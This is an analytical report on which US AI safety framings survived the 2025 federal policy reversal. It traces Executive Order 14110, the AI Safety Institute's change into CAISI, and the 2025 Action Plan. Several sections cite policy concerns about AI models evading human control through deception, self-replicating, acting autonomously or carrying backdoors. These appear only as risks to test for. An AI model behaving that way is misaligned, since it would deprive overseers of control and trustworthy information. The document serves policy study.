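# Which AI safety framings survived the 2025 United States policy reversal

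## What a framing is and how its survival can be tested

United States AI safety policy consists of the orders, statutes, agency programmes and agreements that federal and state governments use to try to limit harm from AI systems. Until January 2025, its main federal instrument was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. "The reversal" means all the federal changes between January and July 2025, which ended in a new national AI policy.

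A president who revokes an order cancels its instructions to agencies, but its account of what is dangerous about AI and who should deal with it may survive. Whether it did can be tested by checking which accounts reappear in what officials and legislators have written since the 2025 reversal, including laws in California, New York and Illinois on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models) and the bills before Congress in late 2026.

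### A policy and the problem behind it

A framing, or problem definition, is a statement of what the problem is, what causes it, who is responsible and what kind of remedy fits. Weiss (1989), in *The powers of problem definition*, similarly describes it as a package of ideas about the causes and consequences of something undesirable, with a theory of how to improve it. A policy is what a government does based on a framing, such as issuing an order, opening an office or putting a duty on a company. Peters, in *The Problem of Policy Problems*, observes that students of policy design understand these instruments much better than the problems behind them.

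Weiss's own example is federal paperwork. From the 1930s to 1974, officials in Washington held that the government needed information, that agencies were the right judges of what they needed, and that a burden was unreasonable only when two agencies asked the same people the same thing. Congress wrote this view into the Federal Reports Act of 1942, under which the Bureau of the Budget checked agencies' forms for duplication and approved nearly all of them. The consensus lasted through the Korean War and administrations of both parties. After 1974, President Ford and a small group in Congress argued instead that unchecked officials will ask for too much. Congress did not repeal the 1942 Act until 1980, so the law outlasted the problem definition behind it by about six years. The 2025 reversal raises the possibility that a problem definition can also last longer than the law based on it.

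One reason to think a definition can survive a new president is that many of the people who hold it don't work for him. Weiss found that the ideas about paperwork had taken hold among political appointees, congressional committee staff, lobbyists for business and state governments, and elected officials, groups that were only loosely connected. A new president can replace the appointees but not the committee staff. In the AI case, he also can't replace state legislators or the researchers who work out how to test a model.

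John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) suggests another reason. Kingdon, as DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise him, divided policymaking into a problem stream, a policy stream and a politics stream. In the problem stream, people come to see some condition as needing attention. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals, often for years. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of administration and the public mood. Major change becomes possible when someone joins all three during a short "policy window". Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) add that attention often jumps to a different problem before anyone can consider options from scratch, so the solution may have to exist beforehand. On this model, an election changes the politics stream but leaves the specialists' proposals largely intact and available for the next window. However, most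 windows close before anyone uses them, and governments never adopt some of the policies that do reach their agendas, a puzzle Signé (2026) examines in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*.

Deborah Stone's article *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (*Political Science Quarterly*, 1989) deals with the causal part of a framing. It argues that political actors compete to establish the cause of a problem because whoever establishes it also settles who is to blame. Stone distinguished four kinds of cause, which the textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* lists as accidental (a flood), intentional (a company that knowingly pollutes), mechanical and inadvertent. A cause is mechanical when people set up a device or routine that then does harm without further direction, and inadvertent when a deliberate act has side effects nobody wanted.

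The choice between them affects which remedy lawmakers favor. Suppose someone uses an AI model to help make a pathogen, which can be called "misuse" under either interpretation. Lawmakers who see an intentional cause will blame the user and favor a criminal law, while those who see an inadvertent one will blame the developer for releasing the model without checking what it could do, and favor a duty to check.

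Problem definition continues throughout the policy process. Rochefort and Cobb (1993), in *Problem Definition, Agenda Access, and Policy Choice*, find it at work when advocates raise an issue, when officials design a programme and when legislators enact it. A sponsor may introduce a bill with one account of the problem and see it pass with another.

### Why some policies last and others unravel

Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* follows reforms in taxes, farm subsidies, airline regulation, emissions trading and other fields after they became law. Patashnik concludes that the reforms that last break up the old policy subsystem (the settled group of agencies, committees and interest groups around an issue) and rearrange the politics. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, notes that Patashnik chose an especially hard class of reform, measures that benefit the general public but have no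 powerful interest groups behind them. Rules against catastrophic AI risk arguably belong to that class, since almost everyone would benefit a little and a few companies would bear the cost.

The Tax Reform Act of 1986 is a good illustration. Congress cut tax rates and paid for the cuts by closing loopholes, and admirers in both parties considered it a landmark. But after George H. W. Bush won the presidency in 1988, he pushed for new corporate loopholes, even though he had been vice president when the Act passed, as Patashnik and Zelizer recount in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*. Within a decade of the Act, rates had gone up and many of the old tax benefits were back. According to Tax Notes, the reform profoundly changed tax policy but did nothing to change tax politics. Mehrotra and Bayer also write of the Act "unraveling", but they note that later Congresses never completely overturned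 it. A yes-or-no test of survival would miss the parts that lasted.

In *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, Patashnik and R. Kent Weaver (2020) use the same findings to advise analysts to ask whether a proposal is likely to generate self-reinforcing or self-undermining feedback. A policy reinforces itself when it gives people something they would lose if it were repealed. An order in force for less than fifteen months had little time to do that.

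### The framings

Five framings of the AI problem were in circulation before the reversal, and each can be followed through the later texts.

- Catastrophic misuse. People use AI models to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, or to carry out serious cyberattacks. The attacker is the direct cause, but the developer is in a position to prevent the harm, by testing for dangerous abilities and by guarding the model.
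- Loss of control. An AI system acts outside the control of its developer or user. Nobody intends the harm, responsibility falls on the developer, and the usual remedies are evaluation, monitoring and the reporting of incidents.
- The frontier model as the object of regulation. Danger grows with the general ability of a model, whatever anyone uses it for, so the law should attach to the few companies that build the most capable ones.
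- Pre-deployment testing. Nobody outside the company knows what a new model can do until it is already in use. Government or outside experts should therefore evaluate it before release.
- Bias and civil rights. Employers, lenders, landlords and public agencies rely on AI systems that treat people unfairly because of race, sex, disability and the like. The users of the system share responsibility with its makers, and the remedies are audits, impact assessments and existing anti-discrimination law.

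The list mixes different types of framing. Misuse, loss of control and bias are kinds of harm, the frontier model is a target for regulation, and pre-deployment testing is a remedy. A government could keep the tests but change what it tests for, and this has to count as less than full survival.

### Six parts that can persist separately

In this report, a framing survives if its substance reappears in an official text written after the reversal, even if the original words or duties do not return. Six things can each come back or disappear independently.

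| Part | What to look for in the later text |
|---|---|
| Word | The same term, such as "safety" or "bias" |
| Definition | The same harm with the same cause |
| Coverage | The same rule for which models or companies fall under the text |
| Remedy | The same kind of action: a test, a report, a prohibition |
| Institution | The same office doing the same work, under whatever name |
| Legal force | The same power to compel, or a weaker or stronger one |

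The substance of the misuse, loss of control and bias framings is in their definitions. The substance of the frontier model framing is in its coverage rule, and that of the pre-deployment testing framing is in its remedy. The remaining parts of a framing show what condition it survived in.

Weiss's paperwork case shows how far the six can diverge. Between 1942 and 1980 the word changed from "information" to "paperwork", and the definition changed altogether. Coverage widened, at least in the official vocabulary, to include tax forms, which the 1942 Act had left out of its clearance system. The remedy was still clearance of each request by a central office, but the criteria became much stricter. From 1976 an agency had to show how it would use the answers. The institution remained the Bureau of the Budget, which became the Office of Management and Budget in 1970. Legal force came first from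 a statute, then from presidential directives, and then from a statute again. An observer who tracked only the institution would have missed most of these changes.

Some kinds of evidence therefore deserve more weight than others. An operative definition, the clause that decides which risks or models a text covers, deserves the most because a company's duties depend on it. *Comparing framing problem definition and WPR* (Bacchi, 2018) offers some support for reading texts this way. It contrasts the literature on framing, which treats problem definitions as rival interpretations that advocates use to win support, with Bacchi's own method, "What's the problem represented to be?", which starts from what a government proposes to do and works back to the problem implied. Amendments are also valuable because successive versions of a bill show what its sponsors gave up and what they refused to give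 up. Budgets matter because repeal is only one way to undo a law. Patashnik and Zelizer list two others, depriving a programme of resources and enacting a new policy that makes the old one ineffective, and either can leave the original text unrepealed.

Speeches and names are weak evidence of whether a framing has survived. In March 1976 Ford ordered the executive agencies to cut the number of their forms by 10 per cent. They complied, but according to Weiss often by stapling several short forms together into one long one. The abolition of an office can be just as superficial. Patashnik and Zelizer cite Herbert Kaufman's 1976 finding that when the government eliminates an agency, its programmes tend to move to another part of the bureaucracy, although they add that later research has found real terminations to be more common than Kaufman thought. Still, a speech or a new name is a reason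 to read the next statute closely. Members of Congress borrowed language from Ford's speeches for their bills, and Weiss argues that the official use of "burden" for any reply to a federal form made the government's requests for information look less legitimate.

### Legal durability and the compute threshold

A text's legal force also affects how long it is likely to last. An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch, under powers that the Constitution or a statute gives him. The next president can revoke it without Congress, though regulations agencies issued under it generally stay in place until the agencies withdraw them.

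A president cannot revoke a state statute, which stays in force until the state's legislature amends or repeals it, a court strikes it down, or Congress displaces it with federal law (preemption). Patashnik and Zelizer explain that statutes are hard to change because opponents can block a bill at so many points in American lawmaking. Statutes can still be repealed quickly, though. Congress passed the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act in 1988 and repealed it 16 months later, as the IBM Center for The Business of Government notes.

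An agency agreement is a memorandum or contract, such as one under which a company lets a federal office test its models. A voluntary agreement lasts only as long as both sides want it to. It can continue through a change of president, or lapse, without any public decision.

One technical concept decides coverage in many of the AI texts. A training-compute threshold is a limit on the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers perform in training a model. A common estimate for language models is

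operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. A model with a trillion parameters, all of them in use for every token, would reach 10^26 operations, the line in the state laws, after about 17 trillion tokens. The figure measures what went into a model and is only a rough proxy for what the model can do, since better training methods get more ability out of the same computation. Stone, in a passage that the FrameWorks Institute's *Framing and policy making* quotes, calls policymaking a constant struggle over criteria for classification and the boundaries of categories. A compute threshold is such a boundary, and a legislator who moves it changes who has the problem without touching a word of the definition.

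### Limits of the test

The evidence comes from one country and one change of government, with no parallel case in which the same framings were used under a friendly administration. The texts are few and not independent. Legislators copy from other legislatures, and the same experts and companies comment on bill after bill, so a definition found in three laws may have been drafted only once. The period is also short. In the paperwork case, policy changed four to seven years after the definition did, with opposition that Weiss describes as weak to nonexistent. By October 2026, fewer than two years had passed since the revocation of Executive Order 14110.

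The survival of a definition does not show why it survived. It may last because it was well formulated, or because of industry interests, institutional continuity, foreign rules or events, and the wording will often be the same in each case. Patashnik and Zelizer doubt that any single variable can explain why a policy takes hold. They borrow the political scientist Eric Schickler's idea that institutional reforms are "common carriers" for several interests at once, some of them conflicting. For example, two senators can vote for the same definition of catastrophic risk, one to restrain the AI companies and the other to spare them fifty different state laws.

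## What the federal government defined as the problem, 2023 to January 2025

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is 36 pages long and assigns tasks to almost every federal department. *By the Numbers* (2023), from Stanford University's AI institute, Stanford HAI, counts 150 separate requirements. All five framings appear among them, but the provisions on catastrophic risk depend heavily on one defined term, "dual-use foundation model".

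### The dual-use foundation model

"Dual-use" is an export-control term for goods with both civilian and military uses. Under section 3(k) of the order, a model counted as dual-use only if it met criteria for both its type and its capabilities.

The definition is limited to large general-purpose models. These have at least tens of billions of parameters, apply across a wide range of contexts, and learn from broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting missing pieces of the data, without human-added labels). The definition excludes programs that only compose music, whatever their size, and specialised chemistry models, even dangerous ones.

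The model must also show high performance, or be easy to modify so that it does, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. Technical safeguards don't exempt a model, so a chatbot that refuses questions about nerve agents still meets this part of the definition if the underlying model has the dangerous ability.

The order then gives three examples of serious risk, introduced by "such as", so the list is open.

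The weapons example is a model "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, synthesize, acquire or use CBRN weapons. The comparison is between what a novice could do with the model and without it. A model that helped only trained virologists wouldn't match the example, although it might still fall under the general wording on public health. The example sets no threshold for how much help counts as "substantial".

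The cyber example is a model that enables powerful attacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets. The model does work that would otherwise take skilled people, and the attacker may do little more than choose a victim.

The last example is a model "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". This is a narrow form of the loss of control framing. The clause doesn't specify whether the model or a person using it does the evading. It also requires deceit, so an AI agent that openly exceeded its instructions would not fit, although it would be outside its developer's control by any ordinary standard. Still, the clause gave loss of control the same rank as weapons and cyberattacks in the legal definition.

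### The duty to report

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 to place duties on private companies. The Act lets the president demand information from them to judge whether American industry can support the national defense. Biden directed the Commerce Department to use this power within 90 days.

Companies developing "potential" dual-use foundation models were to report their training plans and how they secured the training process. They were also to report who held the model weights (the parameters, which a thief could use to run the model), how they protected the weights, and how the models did in red-team tests, in which testers try to bring out dangerous behaviour. The reporting duty did not let Commerce stop a training run or delay a release.

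Commerce was also to decide which models and computing clusters were large enough to count. Until it did, default figures applied:

- 10^26 operations for any model;
- 10^23 operations for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes and proteins;
- 10^20 operations per second, at theoretical peak, for a computing cluster in a single data centre.

A cluster at that last threshold, running at its peak speed, would need a million seconds (under twelve days) to perform 10^26 operations. Real clusters run well below their peak, so several weeks is more realistic.

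The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one, and the order gives no reason. A plausible reason is that a model trained on genomes needs much less computation to become useful for designing a pathogen. But the threshold fits poorly with the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, a biological model with five billion parameters would reach 10^23 operations after about 3.3 trillion tokens. It would then exceed the reporting threshold, but it would have too few parameters, and probably too narrow a use, to meet the definition.

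Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, to companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. It then proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September. Companies would notify the bureau every quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations that they planned for the next six months, and would have 30 days to answer the bureau's follow-up questions. Officials estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, that the paperwork would take them 5,000 hours a year in total, and that the compute threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". They left biological models to a separate survey.

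The proposed rule kept the three dangers in the definition, but whether a company had to report depended only on how much computation it planned to use. This was practical because a developer knows its computing budget before training but finds out what the model can do afterwards. The coverage rule could also work without agreement on how dangerous the models were.

The bureau's justification for the rule was mostly about defense. It wrote that the government needed to know whether American companies were building enough of these models for the defense industry, and whether the models were reliable and secure against cyberattack. It added only at the end that adversaries or non-state actors might use them to develop weapons. Much of this emphasis is due to the Defense Production Act, which is about industrial capacity. As a result, an administration with no interest in "AI safety" could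 largely accept the government's fullest legal case for collecting safety information.

The rule never took effect, and Commerce issued no final version before Biden left office. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still described it as a proposal, based on a copy from 15 November 2024.

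### Bias, workers and consumers in the same order

The definition and the reporting duty take up less than two of the order's 36 pages. Section 4, on safety and security, takes up about eight, but much of it covers subjects other than frontier models, such as critical infrastructure and the labelling of AI-generated images. Sections 6 to 8, on workers, civil rights and consumers, take up about seven, including three on civil rights. The order therefore gave bias and civil rights, together with worker and consumer protection, about as much space as safety, and far more than frontier models.

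Biden used stronger language for this framing than for the other. He wrote that his administration "cannot—and will not—tolerate" the use of AI to disadvantage people already denied equal opportunity, and he named hiring, housing and healthcare as areas where this had happened.

The remedies were milder. The Attorney General was to convene the heads of the federal civil rights offices within 90 days, and to report within a year on AI in sentencing, parole, policing and prisons. The Labor Department was to publish guidance for federal contractors that use AI in hiring, and the housing department was to explain how tenant-screening software could violate the Fair Housing Act. Because the regulators of mortgage and consumer lending run independent agencies, Biden only "encouraged" them to consider requiring bias checks on lending models. Most of this was guidance on existing laws. Guidance is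 easy to withdraw, but the laws themselves, including the Fair Housing Act, don't depend on any executive order.

The civil rights framing had more force inside the government. Section 10 of the order required the White House budget office to set minimum practices for agencies whose AI systems affect people's rights or safety. These included assessing and reducing discrimination, giving notice that AI is in use, and offering human review of adverse decisions. The budget office set these practices in March 2024 in Memorandum M-24-10, which Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* presents as the order's counterpart on agencies' own use of AI.

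The two framings also used the same terms. The order defined red-teaming to include searching for "harmful or discriminatory outputs". Section 8 set up an "AI safety program" in the health department to track clinical errors, including harm to patients through bias. In 2023, "safety" in a federal text could mean protection from a biological weapon or from a biased diagnostic tool, so anyone who later attacked or defended "AI safety" could have meant either.

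### Where the catastrophic definition came from

On 6 July 2023, almost four months before the order, 24 researchers published the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). It defined "frontier AI" as highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The paper gave three reasons why ordinary regulation would struggle with these models: dangerous abilities can emerge unexpectedly during development, a deployed model is hard to protect against misuse, and a model can spread quickly once someone has released or stolen it.

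Their examples of dangerous abilities closely resemble the order's. The table lists them alongside the order's definition. It also includes the tests whose results companies were to report until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, had written testing guidance.

| Danger | Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | The order's definition | Interim tests to report |
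|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Non-experts designing and making new biological or chemical weapons | Non-experts designing, making, acquiring or using CBRN weapons | Easier access to biological weapons for non-state actors |
| Cyber | Unprecedented offensive abilities that could cause catastrophic harm | Automated discovery and exploitation of flaws | Discovery of flaws and development of exploits |
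| Control | Evading human control by deception and obfuscation | Permitting the evasion of human control or oversight by deception or obfuscation | Self-replication or propagation |
| Persuasion | Highly persuasive, individually tailored disinformation | Not listed | Use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events |

The wording on control is nearly identical in the two documents, but its meaning is clearer in the paper. Anderljung and colleagues were referring to AI systems that learn to deceive their users, a risk they considered uncertain but thought it would be rash to dismiss. The order's definition leaves out disinformation, which the paper's had included. The order mentions disinformation as a social harm and handles AI-generated content mainly through labelling.

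The threshold also appears in an appendix to the paper, which proposes, as one "simple approach", covering any foundation model trained with more than a set amount of computation, "for example" 10^26 operations. Its advantages were that anyone could apply it objectively and before training, and that companies able to afford so much computation could also afford to comply. The paper suggests that the threshold might fall over time to allow for better training methods. It makes no firm recommendation and describes its own definition of frontier AI as too imprecise for regulation. The order nevertheless adopted the number as a default, and California legislators used it again in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed.

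Biden's order adopted only part of what the paper proposed. The paper called for a process to set safety standards, registration and reporting requirements, and a way to enforce the standards, possibly through licensing. The order's NIST guidelines correspond to the standards, and its reporting duty under the Defense Production Act corresponds to the reporting requirements. The order contains no licensing requirement and no penalty for releasing an unsafe model.

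The companies' voluntary commitments were a second source. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed, among other things, to test new models internally and externally before release. The pledge covered models more powerful than "the current industry frontier". The companies promised to give particular attention to weapons, cyber capabilities, the use of tools and control of physical systems, self-replication, and societal risks such as bias and discrimination. The order's list of interim tests follows the same sequence but omits the last item, societal risks. So the definition of a dangerous model seems to come from the researchers' work, and the list of tests from the companies' pledge.

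Governments issued the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, so it cannot have been a source in the same way. At the British summit on AI safety, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to describe frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models and some narrow systems that could cause similar harm. They singled out cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and they distinguished deliberate misuse from unintended problems of control. The declaration shows how widely governments had accepted this account of the problem by the time of the order.

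The order also helped make "frontier" an official word. Its definition doesn't use the word, and a year later a memo from the law firm Paul, Weiss, *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data*, still treated "frontier AI" as a colloquial name for dual-use models. But in October 2024 Biden signed the National Security Memorandum on AI that the order had called for, and it referred to "frontier AI models" throughout.

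The public record only partly shows who put these ideas into the order. The order acknowledges the voluntary commitments and directs the State Department to promote them abroad. Politico reported in December 2023 that staff of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, had taken part in the drafting. The matching text suggests that the drafters worked from *Frontier AI Regulation*. This inference is strong for the clause on human control, which the drafters seem unlikely to have come up with independently. It is weaker for the threshold, since 10^26 is a round number just above the training compute of the largest models of the time. Both texts could also derive from unpublished drafts and conversations.

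Employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft helped write the paper. Their involvement shows that companies had access to the discussion, but it is poor evidence of what the companies wanted from it. The paper states that being listed as an author implied no endorsement by anyone's employer, and it proposes that governments consider licensing these companies' products. It also acknowledges the risk of industry influence, warning that rules based on private-sector expertise could end up biased towards industry.

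### The AI Safety Institute

The order gives most of the technical work on testing to NIST and does not mention an AI Safety Institute (AISI). Vice President Harris announced the AISI on 1 November 2023, while in Britain for the summit, and Commerce set it up inside NIST without a statute from Congress.

The AI Safety Institute's job was to work out how to test advanced models, write guidelines for developers and carry out its own evaluations. It had no power to regulate. In February 2024 Commerce appointed Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, as its director and launched a consortium to help with the work. The consortium's more than 200 members included AI companies, universities, civil society groups and businesses that use AI. The institute could draw on their expertise, and many organisations gained a modest stake in its survival.

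On 29 August 2024, the institute announced pre-deployment testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after public release, and would collaborate with it on research into evaluating and reducing risks. The agreements were voluntary, and the institute could not veto a release.

Within months, the institute used this access to evaluate two models with its British counterpart. They published results for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and for OpenAI's o1 in December. Both evaluations tested biological capabilities, cyber capabilities, and software and AI development. The testers also tried to get past Claude's safeguards. Neither evaluation tested for discrimination. The institute's public language was about "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI in general, but its tests of new models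 were already mostly about national security.

### What was in force on 19 January 2025

Biden's order was in force until January 20, 2025, when Trump revoked it through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The budget office's memorandum bound federal agencies, so the bias and civil rights framing had practical force inside the government. The National Security Memorandum, also in effect, made the AISI the main federal contact for companies that wanted their models tested, which gave the institute a mandate outside the order. The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were in effect too, and NIST had published a voluntary guide to the risks of generative AI that covered both CBRN information and harmful bias.

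Many of the measures for frontier models were unfinished. Companies had answered the January 2024 survey, but no quarterly reporting system existed, and Commerce had not replaced the order's default thresholds. A rule that would have required cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models was still a proposal. The institute had released a second draft of its guidelines on preventing the misuse of dual-use foundation models for comment days before the change of president.

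## The reversal, January to July 2025

In their 2024 platform, quoted in The National, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's order, which they said hindered innovation and imposed "radical left-wing ideas" on AI development. Their complaint was not about biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. In its first six months, the new administration treated those dangers quite differently from civil rights.

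### Two orders in January

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI on the day he took office. It was one of 78 actions that he cancelled in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). He justified the cancellations by attacking diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes, border policy and climate policy. He gave no reason specific to AI and did not dispute Biden's account of what makes a model dangerous.

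The instruction to collect reports from AI developers lapsed with Biden's order, but the Defense Production Act, on which he had based it, remained available to later presidents. The National Security Memorandum of October 2024 was not on the list. Trump gave his national security adviser 45 days to review all such memoranda from Biden's term and recommend which to rescind. He notified Congress of the revocation in March, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). He added that the national emergency over malicious cyber activity, which dates from a 2015 order that Biden's order had amended, was still in effect.

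On 23 January Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which the Federal Register (2025) published as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. Its one-sentence policy is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The only fault in AI systems that Trump mentioned was "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The word "bias" had returned within three days with a different meaning. Biden had used it for systems that treated people unfairly because of their race, sex or disability, often through flawed data or careless use, whereas Trump used it for systems that promoted a political view, and "engineered" implies that someone had designed them to do so.

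In Section 5 of the new order, Trump told his advisers on science, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security to review everything agencies had done under the old order and identify anything that was inconsistent with the dominance policy or might "present obstacles to" it. Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, and to grant whatever exemptions the law allowed in the meantime. An agency could keep a programme that passed this review, so a weapons test that companies took part in voluntarily had a much better chance of surviving than a reporting duty. Trump also gave the budget office 60 days to revise its two memoranda on the government's own use and purchase of AI, and gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. Until that plan appeared, agencies had no official statement of which dangers still counted.

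### "Safety" becomes a word to avoid

On 11 February, Vice President JD Vance spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a successor to the 2023 British summit. According to the R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, an approving account from a free-market think tank, he said his subject was "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, which he described as the theme of an earlier conference. The Washington Times (2025) reported his best-known line: "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety."

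Vance was mostly arguing against European regulation. The first two priorities he listed were to keep American AI the "gold standard worldwide" and to prevent "excessive regulation" from killing the industry (Boston Global Forum, *Four Pillars Roundup*, 2025). He also conceded, in a line most summaries of the speech omit, that he didn't mean "that all concerns about safety go out the window" (Hodges, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, 2025). More than 60 countries signed a joint statement at the summit, but the Associated Press (2025) reported that the United States did not.

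Britain didn't sign either. Days later it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would no longer work on bias or on disinformation spread with AI, as Fortune (2025) reported. Britain had a Labour government, so the move from "safety" to "security" was not limited to American Republicans. But British ministers may have been influenced by Washington, and two renamings within four months are hardly independent evidence of a broader shift.

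In March, NIST sent members of the AISI's consortium a revised cooperative research and development agreement, which sets the terms of their work with the agency. Drawing on a Wired report, Smith (2025) writes in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* that NIST told these partners to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". NIST also removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. The earlier agreement had encouraged them to look for bias and discrimination in model outputs.

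Biometric Update, a trade publication, describes a broader instruction to remove all references to the three terms from the scientists' objectives. This difference matters because a list of skills affects which experts NIST looks for, while removing terms from the objectives would stop particular research. Smith's version is more specific, and it mentions no change to the consortium's work on weapons or cyberattacks, where the AISI had concentrated its own tests.

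The new priority copies language from Executive Order 14179 almost word for word, six weeks after Trump signed it. In April, Whitford (2025) wrote in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that the directive on ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists and their partners, and that it raised questions about how NIST would study and evaluate powerful AI systems.

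### From AISI to CAISI

In February it was unclear whether the AISI would survive. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left that month, and Fortune reported fears that the administration's layoffs would severely cut the institute's staff. Fortune also pointed out that such cuts would not fit the views of Howard Lutnick, the new Commerce Secretary, who had praised NIST's scientists at his confirmation hearing and said "they understand AI technology".

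On 3 June, Lutnick announced that the office would stay within NIST but become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but he also gave CAISI six tasks, several of them on national security grounds.

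The AISI's mandate had come from several documents. The Commerce Department based its May 2024 strategy on two principles, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024), from ANSI, which coordinates American voluntary standards, describes the institute's scope as all risks, "including those to national security, public safety, and individual rights". The government technology publication MeriTalk lists the problems the institute set out to solve, including a lack of standard metrics for frontier AI and poor testing methods. Biden added more specific duties in the National Security Memorandum that October. The law firms Covington (2024) and Fenwick summarise its provisions on testing and guidance for developers.

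| Subject | AISI, 2024 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relations with companies | Primary federal point of contact for AI developers | Primary federal point of contact for industry |
| Testing | Voluntary, unclassified, before release | Voluntary agreements and unclassified evaluations, with no mention of release |
| Risks | National security, public safety, individual rights | "Demonstrable risks" to national security, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
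| Guidance | Managing risks to safety, security and trustworthiness from dual-use foundation models | Measuring and improving the security of AI systems |
| Other agencies | Defense, Energy, the intelligence agencies | The same, plus Homeland Security and the White House science office |
| Foreign AI | Not among the strategy's goals | Evaluating adversaries' systems, their adoption and the state of international competition |
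| Work abroad | Coordination on AI safety | Resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments; US dominance of AI standards |

In the rows on companies, testing and other agencies, the wording is close enough to suggest that Lutnick's staff worked from the older texts. An October 2024 fact sheet from Biden's White House (archived by the American Presidency Project) had called the institute industry's "primary port of contact", and Lutnick changed one word of that phrase. His text dropped public safety and individual rights, and added all the material on foreign AI and foreign regulation.

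"Demonstrable" was also new, and Lutnick didn't define it. It could mean that CAISI should study only dangers someone has already shown in a working model, or any danger an experiment could show. The narrower reading would weaken the case for testing new models, since the point of testing them is to look for abilities nobody has seen yet.

The statement does not mention loss of control. The nearest phrase is "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior", which CAISI was to look for in adversaries' AI systems. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that someone builds into a model so that it does harm on command. Deborah Stone would call this an intentional cause, with a foreign government to blame. In loss of control, nobody intends the harm, and the model could equally be American.

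Biden had given the AISI this subject explicitly. In the October 2024 memorandum he told the institute to test whether models could help with cyber operations or with biological and chemical weapons. He also told it to test whether they could carry out malicious behaviour autonomously and automate the development of other models that could do such things. Lutnick kept the weapons and cyber items and left out those on autonomy. The words "such as" leave his list open, so CAISI was free to run the missing tests, but it no longer had instructions to. (Nuclear weapons are also missing from his list. That is no change, because Biden had given nuclear testing to the Energy Department.)

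### The AI Action Plan

On 23 July, the White House published the plan that Trump had ordered. Its summary page, *America's AI Action Plan*, opens by claiming that America is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan itself, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), says that Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", but it then recommends a good deal of work on the dangers that the order had singled out.

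Most of this work is in a section on evaluating frontier models. The drafters wrote that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future". They named cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosives weapons, adding explosives to the CBRN list in Biden's order. CAISI was to lead the evaluations, working with developers and with agencies that have relevant expertise. The phrase "in the near future" is broader than Lutnick's "demonstrable risks" because it allows officials to look for dangers that have yet to appear.

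The plan's drafters gave an unusual reason for testing American models. They reasoned that because America leads in AI, the risks in its models are probably a preview of what foreign adversaries will have. Biden's definition treated the danger as part of the model itself, whoever used it. Under the plan, testing an American model is also a way to gather intelligence about a rival. The tests might be identical, but an official who accepted only the new rationale would have less reason to fix the problems they found.

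In July 2025, federal officials were using the word "frontier" more than ever, but the frontier model framing had not survived in federal policy as a rule for which models were covered. The drafters used the term throughout without defining it, setting a compute threshold or placing any duty on the companies that build such models. CAISI and the developers would have to agree on which models to test.

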